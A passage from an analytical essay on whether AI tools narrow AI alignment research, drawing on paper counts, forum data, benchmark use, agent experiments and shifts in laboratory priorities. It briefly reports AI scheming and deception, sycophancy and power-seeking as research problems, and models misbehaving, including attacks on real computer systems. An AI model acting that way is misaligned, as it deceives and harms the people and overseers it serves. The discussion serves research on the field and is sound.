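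Papers involving companies averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues adjusted for topic, year and the size of the collaboration, company papers still had about 2.1 times as many ($e^{0.761} \approx 2.14$). They speculate that companies may steer other researchers towards their own topics, but didn't test this.

The study is also weak evidence about AI tools. It ends more than two years before ChatGPT appeared and doesn't record how researchers worked. Its explanation is that deep learning became the dominant technique, which could have happened even if no AI researcher used AI as an assistant.

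Later work adds to these findings but does not repeat the test. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers have continued to grow more alike, largely because more of them are about AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows papers at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025 and concludes that topics change in sudden jumps. If so, the plateau that began in 2017 may have been a pause between jumps rather than the start of a long decline.

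### What the maps of the field show

Estimates of the size of alignment research depend heavily on what researchers count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which examines whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, provides the most detailed recent count. Silva and Oduro used an LLM to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

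*Brainrot* (2026) finds about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9%) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (12%) at a similar set of technical conferences, whereas Silva and Oduro count only 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined. Between 2022 and 2025, safety research grew at least tenfold by Silva and Oduro's count and a little over threefold by *Brainrot*'s. Silva and Oduro counted only safety work on highly capable systems and put work on the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category.

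They also gave each of their 2,182 safety papers one main subject:

| Main subject | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (explaining how a model works internally) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
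| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 91 | 4.2% |
| Twelve other subjects | 146 | 6.7% |

The Herfindahl index of these subjects is 0.20, about the same as for five equally common subjects. For the 4,226 ethics papers, which Silva and Oduro divided into 20 subjects, it is 0.14, about the same as for seven. Safety research therefore looks more concentrated, but this depends on how the subjects are labeled. If Silva and Oduro had split interpretability into five equal subjects, the index for safety would be 0.11, lower than for ethics.

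A concentrated field also isn't necessarily narrowing. Silva and Oduro report that safety research shifted over these years from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models, but that shift doesn't show whether the range of subjects grew or shrank.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Silva and Oduro had a second LLM repeat the classification on samples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, but 0.46 for whether either was one of its main goals.

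Other maps put different subjects at the centre. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) groups terms that occur together in peer-reviewed papers, and the largest of its four clusters concerns people and society, including trust and accountability. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorts 497 alignment papers into 206 technical ones and 291 that also treat alignment as a social problem. In 69 papers, its annotators found no clear statement of what the AI should be aligned with.

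*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and finds that safety and ethics researchers form largely separate networks. This separation, like that of AI users in neuroscience, doesn't show how many topics either group covers.

### Forums and company sites

Conference papers are only part of the field's output. Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website for discussion among researchers, and 707 arXiv papers. Yearly output grew from fewer than 20 items to more than 400, and the items fell into five main clusters. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a study of arXiv alone would undercount the field's output and miss most of its theoretical work.

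More recent researchers face the same problem. To build a collection of safety research, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) had to add papers from a list of 35 laboratories and individual authors. Some results never become papers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described an improved way to read out the concepts a model is using at an intermediate step. The page is part of a series on a website run by Anthropic's interpretability team, which warns that it will probably never write papers about some of the results there.

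Conference counts can be misleading, as they are for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Silva and Oduro found only 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception in six years. Yet Apollo Research's main research agenda is to explain when and how scheming will arise, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). A low count may therefore partly reflect where people publish.

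Changes in publishing habits can also look like changes in breadth. Suppose that researchers complete 100 theoretical and 100 applied projects every year, and that 90 of the applied ones always appear on arXiv:

| | Theoretical projects on arXiv | Applied projects on arXiv | Herfindahl index on arXiv | Herfindahl index of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
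| Second year | 50 | 90 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

On arXiv, the field seems to have broadened considerably, although researchers are working on the same things as before.

Researchers can't easily test Evans's 2008 finding in AI alignment, because forum posts usually refer to earlier work through links, which citation databases don't count. The field also never had a large print literature to compare with.

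Popularity could still matter. Forum posts typically show a score based on readers' votes, much like the download counts in the music experiment. Researchers may well read high-scoring posts first and build on them, but the counts and maps of the field don't show whether they do.

### Benchmarks and open-weight models

In alignment research, questions that come with a benchmark and a model to test may be the counterpart of topics with plentiful data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are particularly useful because researchers outside the large companies can examine and retrain them. A developer can prevent both by keeping its model's weights private.

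The published work is consistent with this. Nearly 94% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined use automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. About 38% of the safety papers analyse a model's internal workings, but only 1% study people and fewer than 1% use evidence from deployed systems.

But machine learning conferences may favour papers with automated metrics on any subject, and 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning or language processing conferences, compared with 66% of the ethics papers. It would be better to compare safety papers with other papers at the same conferences. Even then, the high share of safety papers with automated metrics would only show how researchers work, and they might have chosen the same questions without benchmarks.

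Researchers could test the idea with difference-in-differences, comparing problems that gain a benchmark with problems that still have none. The main difficulty is that people may build benchmarks for problems that are already becoming popular.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, used them to retrain a small open-weight model, and tried to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks.

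The agents often converged on one approach. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant approaches in the literature. On two problems, though, the agents switched methods when another worked better. Across all ten problems, the diversity of methods declined only slightly during a run.

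This suggests that AI agents can converge when they work on the same alignment problem. But the experiment's design made convergence more likely, because all the agents ran on the same model, read the same literature survey and could see each other's results. The experiment also doesn't show that people would have tried a wider range of methods. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but these were spread across seven problems, or about four per problem.

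The agents' instructions also affected how novel their methods were. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another LLM judged novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' winning methods were about as novel even without the requirement.

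Chen and colleagues chose the problems themselves, so their experiment is about the breadth of methods, not topics. But it suggests how AI could affect topics. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. The agents need a score to optimize, so they make research cheaper mainly on problems that already have benchmarks. If laboratories respond by doing more of this cheaper work, those problems will take up a larger share of the field. That would not necessarily mean that other problems lose researchers, and the same is true of the growth of AI papers in the natural sciences.

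AI can also help researchers choose topics. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) addresses the concern that AI tools give different people similar suggestions. It attributes the similarity to tools having too little information about each researcher and making each recommendation without using what they have recommended to others. The paper presents a system that tries to correct both problems and tests it with data on 95 AI researchers in five subfields. In 64 blind comparisons, experienced researchers preferred the system's suggestions more often than those of a simpler version for breadth, distinctness and quality.

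This suggests that a tool's design affects how similar its suggestions are, but the comparisons covered only the suggestions, not what anyone went on to study. An effect on the field is plausible but untested, and neither experiment shows how many alignment researchers let AI choose their questions or methods.

### Decisions by a few organisations

Alignment research can also change direction because a laboratory decides it should. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of studying how models think.

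One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers who only read a model's output may miss problems. Another is that the company needs to investigate cases in which its models misbehaved, including attacks on real computer systems. Both reasons concern what AI systems have begun to do, regardless of whether the researchers use AI tools in their own work.

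A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems with more direct practical uses. So two of the field's best-known teams moved in roughly the same direction within about a year. Apollo Research instead made testing today's models for scheming its second priority, behind research on how scheming might develop in future models.

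These decisions can matter a lot because the subfields are small. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of technical AI safety, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on that approach. If a team of 30 left a subfield of 150, a fifth of the work would stop at once. A single team's decision would have little effect on medicine, which has millions of papers.

Laboratories can also influence people outside their permanent staff. The experiment with AI agents and the new method for reading a model's concepts both came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports researchers on projects with the company. It is therefore plausible that when a laboratory changes its priorities, other researchers follow, but the announcements are direct evidence only about the teams that made them.

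Such decisions would complicate any study of whether AI tools narrow alignment research. If a laboratory adopts AI agents in the same year that it drops a research programme, researchers who simply compare its work before and after that year would attribute the effects of both changes to the agents. A better study would compare teams that started using agents at different times within the same laboratory, and count their forum posts and web updates as well as their papers.
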